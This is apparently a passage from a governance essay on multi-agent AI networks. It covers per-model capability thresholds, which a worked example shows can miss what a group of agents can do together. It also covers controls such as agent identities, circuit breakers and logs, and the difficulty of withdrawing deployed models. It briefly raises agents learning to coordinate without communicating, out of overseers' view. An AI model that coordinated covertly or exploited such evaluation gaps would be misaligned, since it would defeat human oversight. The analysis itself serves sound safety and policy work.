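
They give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyzes the trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. If such a network covered enough kinds of work, it might be generally intelligent as a whole even though every agent in it would fail a test for general intelligence.

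The first premise has weakened since they wrote. They noted that most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours. As single models become more general, they need less help from specialized models. The second premise depends on prices. If the best models became very cheap, many businesses would have little reason to maintain narrower ones, though Tomašev and colleagues expect specialized models might still cost slightly less.

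Groups also have problems that individual agents don't. Information gets lost when one agent hands work to another, and a coordinator may choose the wrong agent or accept a bad result. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the network will remain sparse if connecting agents is difficult or expensive, and they present the scenario as a future possibility. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no experiment showing that general ability emerges this way.

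A group of agents could be dangerous, and a problem for the frameworks, without being generally intelligent. It would only need to complete one harmful project that its members could not complete separately, and the large gains from scaffolding already make that plausible.

### What a per-model threshold would measure

Suppose a harmful project has four parts, and four companies each have an agent that specializes in a different part. Each agent succeeds at its specialty 95 percent of the time and at each of the other parts 20 percent of the time. An agent working alone completes the whole project less than 1 percent of the time. If each agent does its specialty, together they complete it 81 percent of the time, or 59 percent if one hand-off in ten fails.

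Each company could test its own agent alone, find a success rate below 1 percent, and correctly report that the agent can't carry out the project. A company could instead test the group with and without its agent. If one of the other agents took over the missing agent's part, the group's success rate would fall from 81 percent to 17 percent. By that measure the agent contributes 64 percentage points, which looks very dangerous, and the other three companies would get the same result for theirs.

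A per-model threshold would therefore measure very different things depending on which other models the model works with. Whether the model crosses the threshold could also change without any change to the model, because another developer might release a model that works better with it.

The existing frameworks offer a partial solution. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds, which could include other companies' agents, and Google already expects several models working together to speed up research. But 50 agents can form about 230,000 different groups of four, so a company could test only a few. A sensible place to start would be combinations that customers already use and any new coordinating software, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better coordinator could suddenly raise a network's abilities.

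They doubt there would be a clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming. Some of this would require data from many companies, and no company's framework can commit its competitors to provide it.

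Tomašev and colleagues would also control the places where agents interact. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and "circuit breakers" would slow or stop abnormal activity, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. Both proposals seem practical for a company that runs a large agent service. Their proposal to keep agents in a market separate from the open internet looks much less practical now that consumer agents send email and buy things. They recognize the difficulty, which is that every connection that makes an agent useful also gives it a way to do harm.

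They add that a network might be easier to govern than one very capable model, because its members have to communicate and outsiders can record what they exchange. This is plausible if the agents use standard channels and keep accurate logs, but less so if they learn to coordinate without communicating. Pricing programs can reportedly do this by watching the market and settling on high prices.

### The cost of taking a model back

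A company can switch off a model it hosts unless it has published the weights. But this ability is of little use if the company is unwilling to accept the consequences of switching the model off.

An early example came on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from its consumer apps at the same time (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users were very unhappy. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the model returned on August 11.

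The replacement had problems of its own. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) explained that GPT-5 consisted of a reasoning model, a faster and less capable model, and a router that chose between them for each request. Altman said the router had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, put the router at the center of the complaints. Customers could not fall back on the old models because OpenAI had removed them on launch day.

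This was an ordinary product decision, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do in an emergency. Users might accept losing a model more readily if the company could show that the model was dangerous. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o that April, users got the previous version back and lost very little. But the August reversal took only days, even though OpenAI already had a newer replacement for the model. A company would probably face stronger resistance if it withdrew its best model because of an inconclusive test.

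Stopping an agent can cause further disruption because it may be in the middle of a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. It may also have delegated work to other agents, which will carry on unless someone stops them too. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping track of everything an agent has delegated and having a safe procedure for resuming interrupted work.

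Withdrawing an agent also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed its long-running model's public post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post and used its method. The post was harmless and even useful, but closing it would have come too late if it had contained a stolen password or instructions for an attack.

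Most published frameworks give conditions for halting deployment. A company could make its promise to halt more credible by keeping an older, tested model ready to take over and practicing the switch on a small share of users. It would then know how long a withdrawal takes, which tasks fail, and how many customers object, before it has to decide under pressure.
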